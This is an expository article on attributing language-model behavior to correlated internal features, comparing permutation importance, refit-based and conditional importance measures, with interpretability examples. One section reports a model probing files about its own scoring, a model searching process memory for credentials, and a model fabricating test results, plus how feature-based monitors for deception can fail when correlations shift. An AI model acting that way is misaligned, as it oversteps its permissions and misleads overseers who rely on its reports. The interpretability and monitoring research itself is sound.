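# Attributing model behavior to internal features when those features are correlated

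## What it means to credit a behavior to an internal feature

Attributing a language model's behavior to an internal feature means crediting something measurable inside the network for what the model wrote. A researcher might report that a model refused a request because its "harmful request" feature was active, or that it praised a poor essay because of a "flattery" feature. Such claims come from interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. For example, OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o while investigating why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in general.

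Attribution becomes harder when features are correlated, that is, when they tend to be active on the same inputs. If two features both become more active whenever a model refuses, a record of its refusals may not show which of the two the refusals depend on. Statisticians face the same problem in regression when predictors such as height and weight carry much of the same information, and they have developed several measures of a predictor's importance in response. Interpretability researchers now apply such measures inside language models. They can also change a feature's value and run the model again, which a statistician working from survey data cannot do.

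### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model uses the final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token. Researchers call the intermediate vectors activations. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) works with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and activation vectors of 768 numbers each. Munigety notes that these numbers are trivial to record but not to interpret. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron seems to respond to several different kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls such neurons "polysemantic".

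A feature is a direction in activation space, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers take to represent a property of the input or of the upcoming output. To measure how strongly a feature is present on a token, they take the dot product of the activation and the direction. They say the feature fires when the result is high.

One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a label from activations. Someone who wants a "harmful request" direction collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the activation at the end of each, and fits weights that score harmful prompts high and harmless ones low. Those weights are the direction. A probe can separate the two groups well using information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Sharkey and colleagues warn in a section heading that probes "detect correlations, rather than causal variables".

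A probe requires someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or more. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result in a form equivalent to this:

h = b + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm + e

Here h is the activation vector and b is a constant. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The first latent has activation z1 on this token, and d1 is the direction it writes back. Most of the z values are zero on any given token. The last term, e, is the part of h that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Training shrinks e, while a penalty on the z values keeps the number of active latents small. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, which had 64 times as many latents as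 h has dimensions, e still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

To label a latent, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most strongly. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat such a label as a hypothesis that still needs testing on new examples. This caution is reasonable because the training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but does not require the latents to match the units the model computes with. Several latents may split one concept, or a specialized latent may absorb part of a broader one, so an inactive latent does not prove that the information is missing.

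### Ablation, patching and steering

In ablation, a researcher replaces a feature's value with one that carries no information about the current input, then measures how the behavior changes. The replacement may be zero or the feature's average over many prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the average as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

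Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with the corresponding saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, the patched activation carries information about the landmark. The language and grammar are the same in both prompts, so they can't explain the change.

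Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) describes adding this vector at every token position and sometimes at several layers. The researcher chooses the multiple and can push the feature well past any value that ordinary text produces.

### Two features that fire together

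The correlation between two features measures how closely they rise and fall together across a set of prompts, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the features "harmful request" and "about to refuse" both fire on 475 prompts, neither fires on another 475, and each fires alone on 25. Their correlation is 0.9. The two features look interchangeable on 950 prompts, so all the evidence that could distinguish them comes from the other 50.

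Real models contain pairs like this one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's internal classification of harm. They also found that an unedited model may refuse an instruction it internally classifies as harmless.

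A toy model of the two features allows exact answers. Let X1 be the strength of the "harmful request" feature and X2 the strength of the "about to refuse" feature, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. We can produce such a pair by drawing X1 from a normal distribution, then multiplying it by 0.9 and adding independent normal noise of variance 0.19 to get X2, which gives X2 a variance of 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. On prompts where X1 equals 2, X2 averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Both features are at the same layer, so editing one doesn't change the other.

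The toy model outputs a refusal score, and a higher score means refusal is more likely. The score is X1 alone in case A and X1 + X2 in case B.

In case A, then, the model does not use X2. X2 correlates with the refusal score only because it correlates with X1, although its label makes it sound like the more direct cause. In case B, the model uses both features equally. Someone who recorded only X2 and the score would see a strong relationship in both cases. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same construction as case A, with an outcome equal to one predictor and a second predictor that is a slightly noisy copy of the first.

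### Four questions that share one name

Researchers use the word "importance" for the answers to at least four questions. Asked of the "harmful request" feature, they run as follows.

- Does the feature predict the behavior? Someone who sees only this feature tries to guess whether the model will refuse.
- Does it add anything beyond the others? The guesser already has every other feature, and now gets this one too.
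- What share of the whole is its due? All the features together predict refusals to some degree, and a rule divides that total among them.
- What happens if someone changes it? A researcher edits the feature and watches the refusals.

Ewald and colleagues use the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers to illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and adding to what other variables already predict. The doctor may want to know which markers are associated with a disease, or whether a given marker is necessary for the best possible prediction or the others could replace it. A marker can be strongly associated with the disease and still be dispensable. According to Ewald and colleagues, no single importance score can give insight into more than one type of association.

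Dividing the total is also difficult because it requires a rule for assigning credit for information that several features carry at once. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) quotes other statisticians' view that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", only definitions with different trade-offs. Researchers can still have reasons to choose one definition over another, but they have to state the estimand, the exact quantity that a method aims to estimate, before comparing results from different methods.

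A record of natural behavior may not contain the answer to the question about change. Verdinelli and Wasserman give the example of asking how an outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger. Nobody can run that experiment on Mary, but a researcher with access to a network's activations can overwrite one and run the model again. The change in output that a specific edit causes, called the intervention effect, depends on the edit, its size and the tokens where it is made. It is also a fact about the edited model. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept a well-controlled edit as support for a causal claim about the manipulation itself, but ask for further evidence before anyone uses it to explain how the unedited model works.

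The distinctions hardly matter in one simple setting. Suppose two features, X1 and X2, are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and the score is b1·X1 + b2·X2. The score's variance is then b1² + b2². X1 alone explains b1² of that variance, and adding X1 to a prediction that already uses X2 explains the same additional amount. That is also the natural share to assign to X1. Editing X1 to be one unit higher changes the score by b1, which gives the same coefficient.

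The agreement extends to curved relationships as long as the features are independent and their contributions add up. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, discuss the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a total among contributors. When inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value lies between two older measures, the variance that the input explains by itself and the variance that remains once all the other inputs are known. In an additive model those two measures are equal, so the Shapley value equals them both.

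Even if features are independent, a behavior can't always be split into separate contributions from each one, because their effects may not be additive. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips and an outcome that equals 1 exactly when the coins differ. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together predict it perfectly.

Correlation can make the answers differ even in a plain linear model. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider an extreme case in which d predictors are exact copies of one another, but only one enters the formula for the outcome, with coefficient β. By itself, that predictor accounts for all the explained variance, β². Leaving it out doesn't reduce the explained variance, because the copies remain. Its Shapley value is β²/d, which is close to zero when there are many copies. Changing that predictor alone by one unit would still change the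 outcome by β. All of these answers are correct, but a reader who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

Language models show similar gaps. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) ranks latents by a statistical measure computed from recorded activations. In one example, Google's model Gemma-2-9B continued "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed this probability, but zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after the fact to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. Munigety's results weakly suggest that they are not freak cases. Among latents in GPT-2 small that responded selectively to particular names, the more selective ones tended to have less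 effect on the output (correlation −0.56), but this result comes from one small model and one task.

### What depends on the answer

Developers already use internal features to monitor their models. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic selected SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) and flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored. This kind of monitor needs a feature that predicts the behavior. A feature that merely accompanies the behavior, like X2 in case A, can work while the correlation lasts, but it may fail without warning if new training or unfamiliar prompts break that correlation.

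Steering requires a feature whose change has the desired effect, and a feature that fires during a behavior can be informative about the behavior but a poor guide to what editing the feature will do. In one session Anthropic examined, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired. Amplifying that feature often led the model to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. This was a surprise, because amplification should have increased the searching if the feature drove it. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but the model then went about the task by ordinary means instead of refusing.

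Researchers also use credit to decide which features to test. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI typically work with a dictionary of 2 million latents, too many to steer one at a time. An earlier method had kept only the latents whose activations differed most between a misbehaving model and a normal one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 latents from that method with the top 100 from a method that estimates each latent's effect on the output. The second list contained more latents that could steer a model toward or away from misaligned answers, and its latents had a larger effect on average. The same held for undesirable validation, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it should not.

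Internal readings serve as evidence when a company judges whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes readings from a tool that translates activations into sentences. In one coding session, an early version of the model reported test results for a simulation it had never run, and at those tokens the tool's output described the passage as fabricated. Anthropic lists the case under "fabrication awareness". If the translation is accurate, the activations contained the information that the results were invented. A reading alone cannot show whether that information influenced what the model wrote, that is, whether changing it would have changed the text.

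## Why shuffling one of two correlated predictors misleads

You can test whether a model depends on a variable by shuffling that variable's values and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced this measure, called permutation importance, for models that average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. It is now widely used with other models because it works with any trained model and requires no further training. An interpretability researcher could use it to rank the input features of a probe that predicts refusals.

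### How the measure works

Take a data set of N rows, where row i holds the predictors x_i and the outcome y_i. Let f be the trained model and L a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction. To score predictor j, shuffle column j across the rows and leave every other column in place. If x_i* is row i after the shuffle, the importance of predictor j is the average rise in error:

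VI_j = (1/N) · Σ [ L(y_i, f(x_i*)) − L(y_i, f(x_i)) ]

Breiman measured each tree's error on the rows left out of that tree's random sample. Shuffling a predictor's column keeps the same values but breaks their link with the outcome, which is meant to imitate the predictor's absence. Shuffling is misleading when predictors are correlated because it also breaks the column's link with the other predictors.

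*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Suppose the records cover 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column assigns about 25 of the 50 positive entries to men. The importance score then depends as much on the model's predictions for pregnant men as on those for pregnant women. The model will output a prediction for a pregnant man, but nothing in its training data determines what that prediction should be.

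The same thing happens in the two-feature example. On natural prompts, the difference X1 − X2 has variance 1 + 1 − 2·0.9 = 0.2, so the two features differ by 1.5 or more on only about 8 prompts in 10,000. Shuffling removes the correlation and raises that variance to 2, so the features differ by 1.5 or more on 29 percent of the shuffled rows. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, plot 100 points from this distribution. The original points form a narrow diagonal band, while many of the shuffled points land in the empty corners on either side.

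### Hooker and Mentch's ten predictors

To test whether such rows distort the scores, Hooker and Mentch generated data for which they knew the right answer. The outcome depended on ten predictors:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Each predictor was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictors were independent except for x1 and x2, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. Because all ten predictors share the same scale, their coefficients give the correct ranking. The most important is x10, followed by x9 and then x1 to x5, which are tied, and x6 is last.

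In each of 50 simulations, Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear regression, and ranked the predictors by permutation importance. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0, all three kinds of model ranked the predictors correctly, with x1 through x5 tied because they have the same coefficient. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regressions still ranked the predictors correctly.

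More data only partly solves the problem. In a variation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so that both should rank below x3, x4 and x5. They tried correlations from 0 to 0.9 and samples of 100 to 5,000 observations. With small samples, the pair ranked too high even when the correlation was weak. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the pair's average rank, counting up from the least important predictor, never fell below 5, although the pair's coefficients imply a rank of 4.

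These errors matter when researchers use the ranking to decide which predictors to keep. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), an expanded version of the same paper, considers a common procedure that repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked predictors. This procedure could discard stronger predictors and end with a cluster of correlated ones that each add little. The same could happen to someone who uses permutation importance to shorten a list of SAE latents before testing them.

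Hooker and Mentch also found that two importance scores disagreed on real data about hourly bicycle rentals. A forest's standard permutation score ranked temperature as important among 14 predictors, but temperature looked quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest on the altered data. Nobody knows the true ranking, so we can't tell from this comparison which score is right, but it shows that the choice of method can change which predictors pass a screening.

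### How flexible models fill the empty corners

Hooker and Mentch blame extrapolation, meaning prediction in regions where the model had little or no training data. They demonstrate it with a simpler simulation that resembles case A. The outcome is x1 plus a little noise, and x2 has no effect but is correlated with x1 at 0.9. They trained a random forest on 200 points and repeated this 100 times.

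The correct prediction depends only on x1. The forests came close to it inside the diagonal band that the data occupied in the x1-x2 plane, but outside the band their predictions also changed with x2. The shuffled points filled the whole square, so much of x2's score came from places where the forests were wrong.

The error arises because a decision tree cuts the map into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. The bottom right corner, where x1 is high and x2 is low, contains almost no points, so a rectangle that covers it must extend until it reaches some data. If it extends upward, it includes points where both predictors are high, and the prediction is about right. If it extends to the left, it includes points where both are low, and the prediction is far too low.

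Suppose x1 and x2 are both 0.9 in some row, the outcome is about 0.9, and the shuffle changes x2 to 0.1. The correct prediction is still 0.9. If 70 percent of the trees predict 0.9 and the other 30 percent predict 0.1, the forest predicts 0.66, and the squared error rises from roughly 0 to 0.06. This rise counts toward the importance of x2, even though x2 has no effect on the outcome.

Trees split on an irrelevant predictor, x2, because it is strongly correlated with a relevant one, x1. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) explain in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that each split in a forest is typically chosen from only a random subset of the predictors. When the subset includes x2 but not x1, splitting on x2 is nearly as good as splitting on x1 would have been.

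Neural networks' errors follow a less regular pattern. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of the same kind and found that the networks disagreed more the farther they were evaluated from the diagonal band of training data. Each network's predictions fluctuated there, which increased the error after shuffling. Hooker and Mentch suspect that these fluctuations are related to the large swings that high-degree polynomials make outside the range of their data, but they did not test this.

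Extrapolation explains how x2 can gain importance when only x1 matters, but it does not fully explain the ten-predictor simulation, where x1 and x2 had equal effects and both gained importance. Hooker and Mentch add a second cause. Two predictors that move together produce a stronger combined signal than two independent ones, so the trees split on the pair more often.

### Why the linear models ranked correctly

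For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch prove a formula for the score. Suppose that least squares gives predictor j the coefficient b_j. Shuffling replaces the predictor's value in each row with a value from a random row, and the prediction changes by b_j times the difference between the two values. The terms for the other predictors stay the same and cancel out. If the column has variance s_j², the squared difference between two randomly chosen values averages 2·s_j². The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the predictors, so they add nothing on average. The expected score is therefore

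VI_j = 2 · b_j² · s_j²

The correlation between predictors does not appear in this formula. In case A of the two-feature example, where the refusal score is X1 alone, shuffling X1 raises the squared error by 2·1²·1 = 2, and shuffling X2 leaves it unchanged. In case B, where the score is X1 + X2, shuffling either feature raises the error by 2. These values would be the same if the two features were independent.

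In case A, shuffling X1 raises the squared error by 2, even though the refusal score has a variance of only 1. Always guessing the mean would give a squared error of 1. The model does worse than that because it still gives X1 its full weight when the value comes from another prompt. Permutation importance is therefore not a share of the explained variance. Some definitions first average the prediction over all the shuffled values, which halves the score to b_j²·s_j² and leaves the ranking of a linear model's predictors unchanged. Hooker and colleagues use both versions.

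Linear models also extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch's linear model extrapolated correctly because they had generated the outcome from a linear formula, which also holds in the corners that contain no data. If the real relationship curved there, the model would predict wrongly, and its score would still reflect only its coefficients. Correlation also makes those coefficients harder to estimate. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about five times as large as with independent predictors. This noise does not systematically favor the correlated pair, and more data reduces it.

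Hooker and colleagues conclude that correlated predictors and a flexible model cause a large bias only in combination. A flexible model trained on independent predictors has data in every region of the predictor space, and a linear model of a linear relationship doesn't need data in every region. The scores mislead when a model has to predict in regions without training data and is flexible enough to get those predictions wrong. Hooker and colleagues note that this combination is very common in practice.

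### Earlier evidence from random forests

Statisticians had noticed the inflated scores about a decade earlier. Strobl and colleagues generated data from twelve predictors. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the rest were independent. The correlated predictors had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Four of the independent ones had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so the two groups should have had matching scores. Over 500 runs, permutation importance greatly overrated the correlated group. The effect was largest when only a few predictors were available at each split in the forest.

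Strobl and colleagues give two reasons why shuffling a correlated predictor misleads. The first is how trees choose their splits. The second is that shuffling preserves the overall pattern of the data only if the predictor is independent of both the outcome and all the other predictors. Dependence on either can therefore produce a positive importance score, but people who use the score usually care only about dependence on the outcome.

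Case A shows a limit to the second reason. X2 is strongly correlated with X1, so shuffling X2 disturbs the data, but its score is exactly 0 because the formula doesn't use it. Correlation can raise a predictor's score only if the model uses that predictor. In practice, flexible models often use irrelevant predictors, for the reasons Hooker and Mentch describe.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated the simulation with 500 replicates of 2,000 observations each. They explained why trees tend to select the fourth predictor, even though its true coefficient is 0. Its correlation of 0.9 with the first three gives it a slope of 0.9·(5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8 when it is the only predictor in a regression. Its correlation with the outcome is about 0.79, compared with −0.36 for an independent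 predictor with a coefficient of −5. A tree's first split uses a single predictor, so the irrelevant predictor is a better choice there than the independent one. In a linear regression on all twelve predictors, by contrast, the average estimate for the fourth coefficient was within about 0.001 of zero.

Nicodemus and colleagues also set every coefficient to zero and kept the correlations. The inflation almost disappeared, and the median scores of correlated and uncorrelated predictors differed by less than 0.014. Correlation therefore spreads the credit for a real signal to predictors correlated with it, rather than creating importance out of pure noise. This false credit is harder to spot because those predictors really are associated with the outcome.

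Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose. Nicodemus and colleagues point out that neighboring genetic markers are correlated because they sit close together on a chromosome. A high score for a marker with no effect of its own can still lead a geneticist to the right region, and further tests can then examine each marker there. It would be a mistake, though, to read the score as the marker's own effect. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, calls such scores "not outright wrong", since there are different concepts of importance, but adds that they may surprise anyone who expects them to behave like regression coefficients.

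Hooker and Mentch also cite *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) as evidence about correlation, but its simulations concern a different problem. Strobl and colleagues drew their predictors independently and varied the number of categories from 2 to 20. When no predictor had any effect, permutation scores averaged close to zero for all of them but varied most for the predictor with 20 categories. In a single run, that predictor could look important by chance, so a suspicious score doesn't always point to correlation.

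### Shuffling as a description of the model

The main defense of permutation importance is that it correctly measures how the trained model responds to the shuffled rows. On this view, if x2 has a positive score, the forest responds to x2, and if that response doesn't match the world well, the error is in the forest. Zhu and Apley similarly treat the model as given and argue that any importance measure can at best describe it accurately.

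Hooker and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish a "model audit", which summarizes a fixed model, from an attempt to estimate how the outcome really depends on the predictors, and their complaint about bias concerns the second. In their case A simulation, the forests did respond to x2, so the positive score described the forests correctly but was misleading about the outcome.

Even as an audit, permutation importance can depend heavily on behavior that natural inputs almost never trigger. For example, suppose one model of the refusal score in case A always returns X1, while a second returns X1 unless the two features differ by 1.5 or more, when it returns X2. The models give the same answer on more than 999 in 1,000 natural prompts, so ordinary testing would hardly tell them apart. Yet the permutation importance of X2 is 0 for the first model and about 1.5 for the second, because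 shuffling puts 29 percent of the rows in the region where the models differ. This result would mislead anyone who wanted to know which feature the second model relies on in normal use.

Zhu and Apley also think the defense leaves the matter unsettled. Permutation importance gives zero importance to any predictor the model ignores, and they want a measure that keeps this property without relying on extrapolation as permutation importance does. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain that extrapolation is a concern because the model was never trained on these combinations and will probably not be given them in an application.

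A model will sometimes receive the unusual combinations of values that shuffling creates. If a sensor fails and returns readings unrelated to the patient, the model receives roughly what a shuffle produces, and permutation importance estimates the resulting loss of accuracy. The score is also relevant when someone plans to control one variable separately from the others. Zhu and Apley use this possibility to argue that a predictor with a large coefficient deserves a high score even if it has always moved with another. An auditor may only want to know whether a model responds to a forbidden variable at all, and any change in its predictions after that variable is shuffled proves that it does.

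Even for these uses, it matters which combinations of values will occur. Shuffling makes the predictor independent of all the others. If new conditions only weaken a correlation from 0.9 to 0.7, the shuffled data will contain far more extreme combinations than the model will face, and the score may overestimate the loss in performance.

The defense does not help someone who wants to explain a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, choose which predictors to keep, or learn what drives the outcome. For these purposes, Hooker and colleagues recommend other measures, such as shuffling a predictor only among rows where the other predictors have similar values, or training a new model without it. These measures instead estimate what the predictor adds to the others.

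A probe that predicts refusals raises a further problem because it is separate from the language model. Shuffling a column of recorded feature values changes the probe's inputs but doesn't affect the language model. If the "about to refuse" feature gets a high score, the probe must respond to that feature for some inputs, though possibly only at combinations of values that the language model never produces. To find out whether the language model responds to the feature, a researcher has to edit the language model's activations.

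## Conditional importance: what a feature adds beyond the others

Hooker and colleagues recommend two alternatives, refitting without the predictor and shuffling it only among similar rows. Under squared error, both estimate the same quantity, which is how much the predictor contributes beyond what all the others provide. Statisticians call this conditional importance.

### Dropping a predictor and refitting

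The simpler procedure is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for predictor).

1. Train a model on all the predictors.
2. Remove predictor j and train a second model on the rest.
3. Measure each model's average error on examples that neither model saw in training.
4. Subtract the first model's error from the second's.

Write μ(X) for the best possible prediction from all the predictors, and μ_−j(X_−j) for the best possible prediction from all of them except j. With squared error, the quantity that LOCO estimates is

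LOCO_j = E[(Y − μ_−j(X_−j))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

Verdinelli and Wasserman like this measure because it is easy to interpret as the rise in squared error when the predictor is unavailable. It also equals the outcome's variance multiplied by the fall in R², the share of variance the model explains.

Refitting matters because the second model can use the remaining predictors to make up for the missing one. In case A, where the refusal score is X1 alone, a model refitted without X1 predicts 0.9·X2 and has a squared error of 0.19. If we kept the old model and set X1 to its average, it would output 0 on every prompt, with an error of 1. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) tested a shortcut of this kind on 5,000 simulated observations with neural networks and boosted trees. The shortcut overestimated the importance of the dropped predictor,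 and its estimates became less reliable as the correlation rose.

When the refitted model is a probe, a low score means only that the other features also carry the information about refusals. The language model might still get that information solely from the dropped feature.

### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

Conditional permutation keeps the trained model and changes the data. Strobl and colleagues' original version sorts rows into bins with similar values of the other predictors and shuffles within each bin. Zhu and Apley point out that with many other predictors, the bins must be wide to contain enough rows, and shuffling within wide bins can again produce unnatural combinations of values. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) use regression instead of bins in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*.

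1. Train a regression that predicts predictor j from all the others.
2. In each row, subtract this prediction from the actual value. The remainder, or residual, is the part of predictor j that the others don't account for.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows and add each one to the prediction in its new row.
4. Run the original model on the altered rows and record the rise in error. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results.

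In the two-feature example, the regression predicts X1 as 0.9·X2. On a prompt where X1 is 2 and X2 is 1.8, the prediction is 1.62 and the residual is 0.38. If the shuffle replaces that residual with −0.30 from another prompt, X1 becomes 1.32, whereas plain shuffling might have changed it to −2.

The altered pairs have the same joint distribution as the original ones, so large gaps between the two features are as rare as on natural prompts. X2's score therefore falls from a high value to 0 for the earlier model that switches to X2 only when the gap is large. X2 also scores 0 for the model that always returns X1.

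Shuffled residuals imitate natural data only under an assumption. Predictor j must equal some function of the other predictors plus noise that is independent of them:

X_j = ν_j(X_−j) + ε_j

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that jointly normal data, like our two features, satisfy this. SAE latents generally don't, because they are mostly zero and, in common designs, never negative. Suppose the regression predicts 3 on a token where the latent is off, leaving a residual of −3. If the shuffle moves that residual to a token with a prediction of 0.1, the latent's new value is −2.9, which the autoencoder could never produce. Latents therefore need a different sampling method, and the theory allows any method that draws from the right conditional distribution.

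### Why the two procedures agree

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that under squared error both procedures target

ψ_j = E[ Var( E[Y | X] | X_−j ) ]

The innermost term, E[Y | X], is the best prediction of Y from all the features. The variance measures how much this prediction changes when every other feature is held fixed and feature j varies as it naturally would given the others. This is what feature j still contributes, and the outer expectation averages it over the data.

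LOCO gives ψ_j because the best prediction without feature j is the average of the full prediction over the values that feature j could take given the other features. The extra squared error is the variance around that average. Conditional permutation compares the full prediction at two independent draws of feature j. The squared difference between the two predictions averages twice their variance, so the error rises by 2·ψ_j, and Du and colleagues halve it. Hooker and colleagues left out this factor when they stated the equality, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues correct the error. Halving doesn't change the ranking of features, but halved scores from one study aren't comparable with unhalved scores from another.

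The agreement holds for squared error but can fail for other measures of error. The score also concerns only the mean outcome. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) repeats an example from Ewald and colleagues in which X1 and X2 are independent and the outcome has mean X1 and variance X2. X2 scores 0, even though it is needed to know how uncertain the outcome is.

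On finite data, the procedures go wrong in different ways. LOCO subtracts the errors of two separately trained models. Zhao and Williamson (2026) show in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* that the importance computed from the fitted models differs from the true ψ_j by the squared misfit of the reduced model minus that of the full model. A useless predictor can therefore get a positive or negative score just because one model trained better than the other.

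Conditional permutation avoids this mismatch because it uses a single outcome model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the score of a useless predictor goes to zero if either the resampling is accurate or the model learns to ignore such predictors. They also added a useless feature, built as a noisy function of the real features, to breast cancer data. The methods that use conditional sampling gave it no importance at any correlation tested. But the second condition, that the model ignores useless predictors, seems less dependable when correlations are strong. In Hooker and Mentch's version of case A, the forests did use the irrelevant predictor, so a correct score would have depended on accurate resampling.

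### The two-feature example, and what happens as the correlation rises

In case A, the best prediction is X1. Once we know X2, the remaining variance of X1 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so X1 scores 0.19 out of a total variance of 1, although it alone drives the refusal score. X2 scores 0, because the prediction doesn't change with X2 when X1 is fixed.

In case B, the refusal score is X1 + X2, with a variance of 1 + 1 + 2·0.9 = 3.8. Without X1, the best prediction is 1.9·X2, which explains 1.9² = 3.61 of that variance and leaves 0.19. X1 therefore scores 0.19 again, and by symmetry so does X2. The two scores add up to 0.38, so 90 percent of the variance (3.42 of 3.8) is credited to neither feature.

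In a linear model with two features of variance 1, a feature with coefficient β scores β²·(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features. The next table shows the scores in both cases as ρ rises. In case A, X2 scores 0 at every ρ.

| Correlation | Score of X1 in case A | Score of each feature in case B | Total variance in case B | Share credited to neither in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
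| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.98 | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

When the features are exact copies, every score is 0, whatever the coefficients. X1 has the same score in both cases at every correlation, so only X2's score can differ between them. At a correlation of 0.99, telling the cases apart requires distinguishing a score of 0 from one of 0.02 when the total variance is nearly 4.

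The scores also don't have to add up to the total variance. If the correlation in case B were −0.9, the two features would mostly cancel and the refusal score would have a variance of only 0.2. Each feature would still score 0.19, so the two scores would add up to 0.38, nearly twice the total.

A table of pairwise correlations won't always reveal that features are redundant. Du and colleagues consider a feature U, distributed symmetrically around zero, and its square, U². The two features have a correlation of 0, yet if the outcome depends only on U², both score 0, because either one is enough to compute it. A feature can also be redundant with many others together. The sum of 100 independent features of variance 1, divided by 10, has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of them, but together they determine it completely, so its conditional score is 0. This kind of redundancy is a serious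 possibility in an SAE dictionary with thousands of latents.

### Is 0.19 an underestimate?

Zhu and Apley consider underestimating a correlated predictor's importance just as worrying as extrapolation. Their example is a linear model with coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.5, in which the first two predictors have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent. The conditional scores are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.25, so the predictor with the smallest coefficient ranks highest. Because someone may later control the correlated predictors separately, Zhu and Apley would score a predictor that enters the formula additively by the variance of its own term, which gives 1, 1 and 0.25 here.

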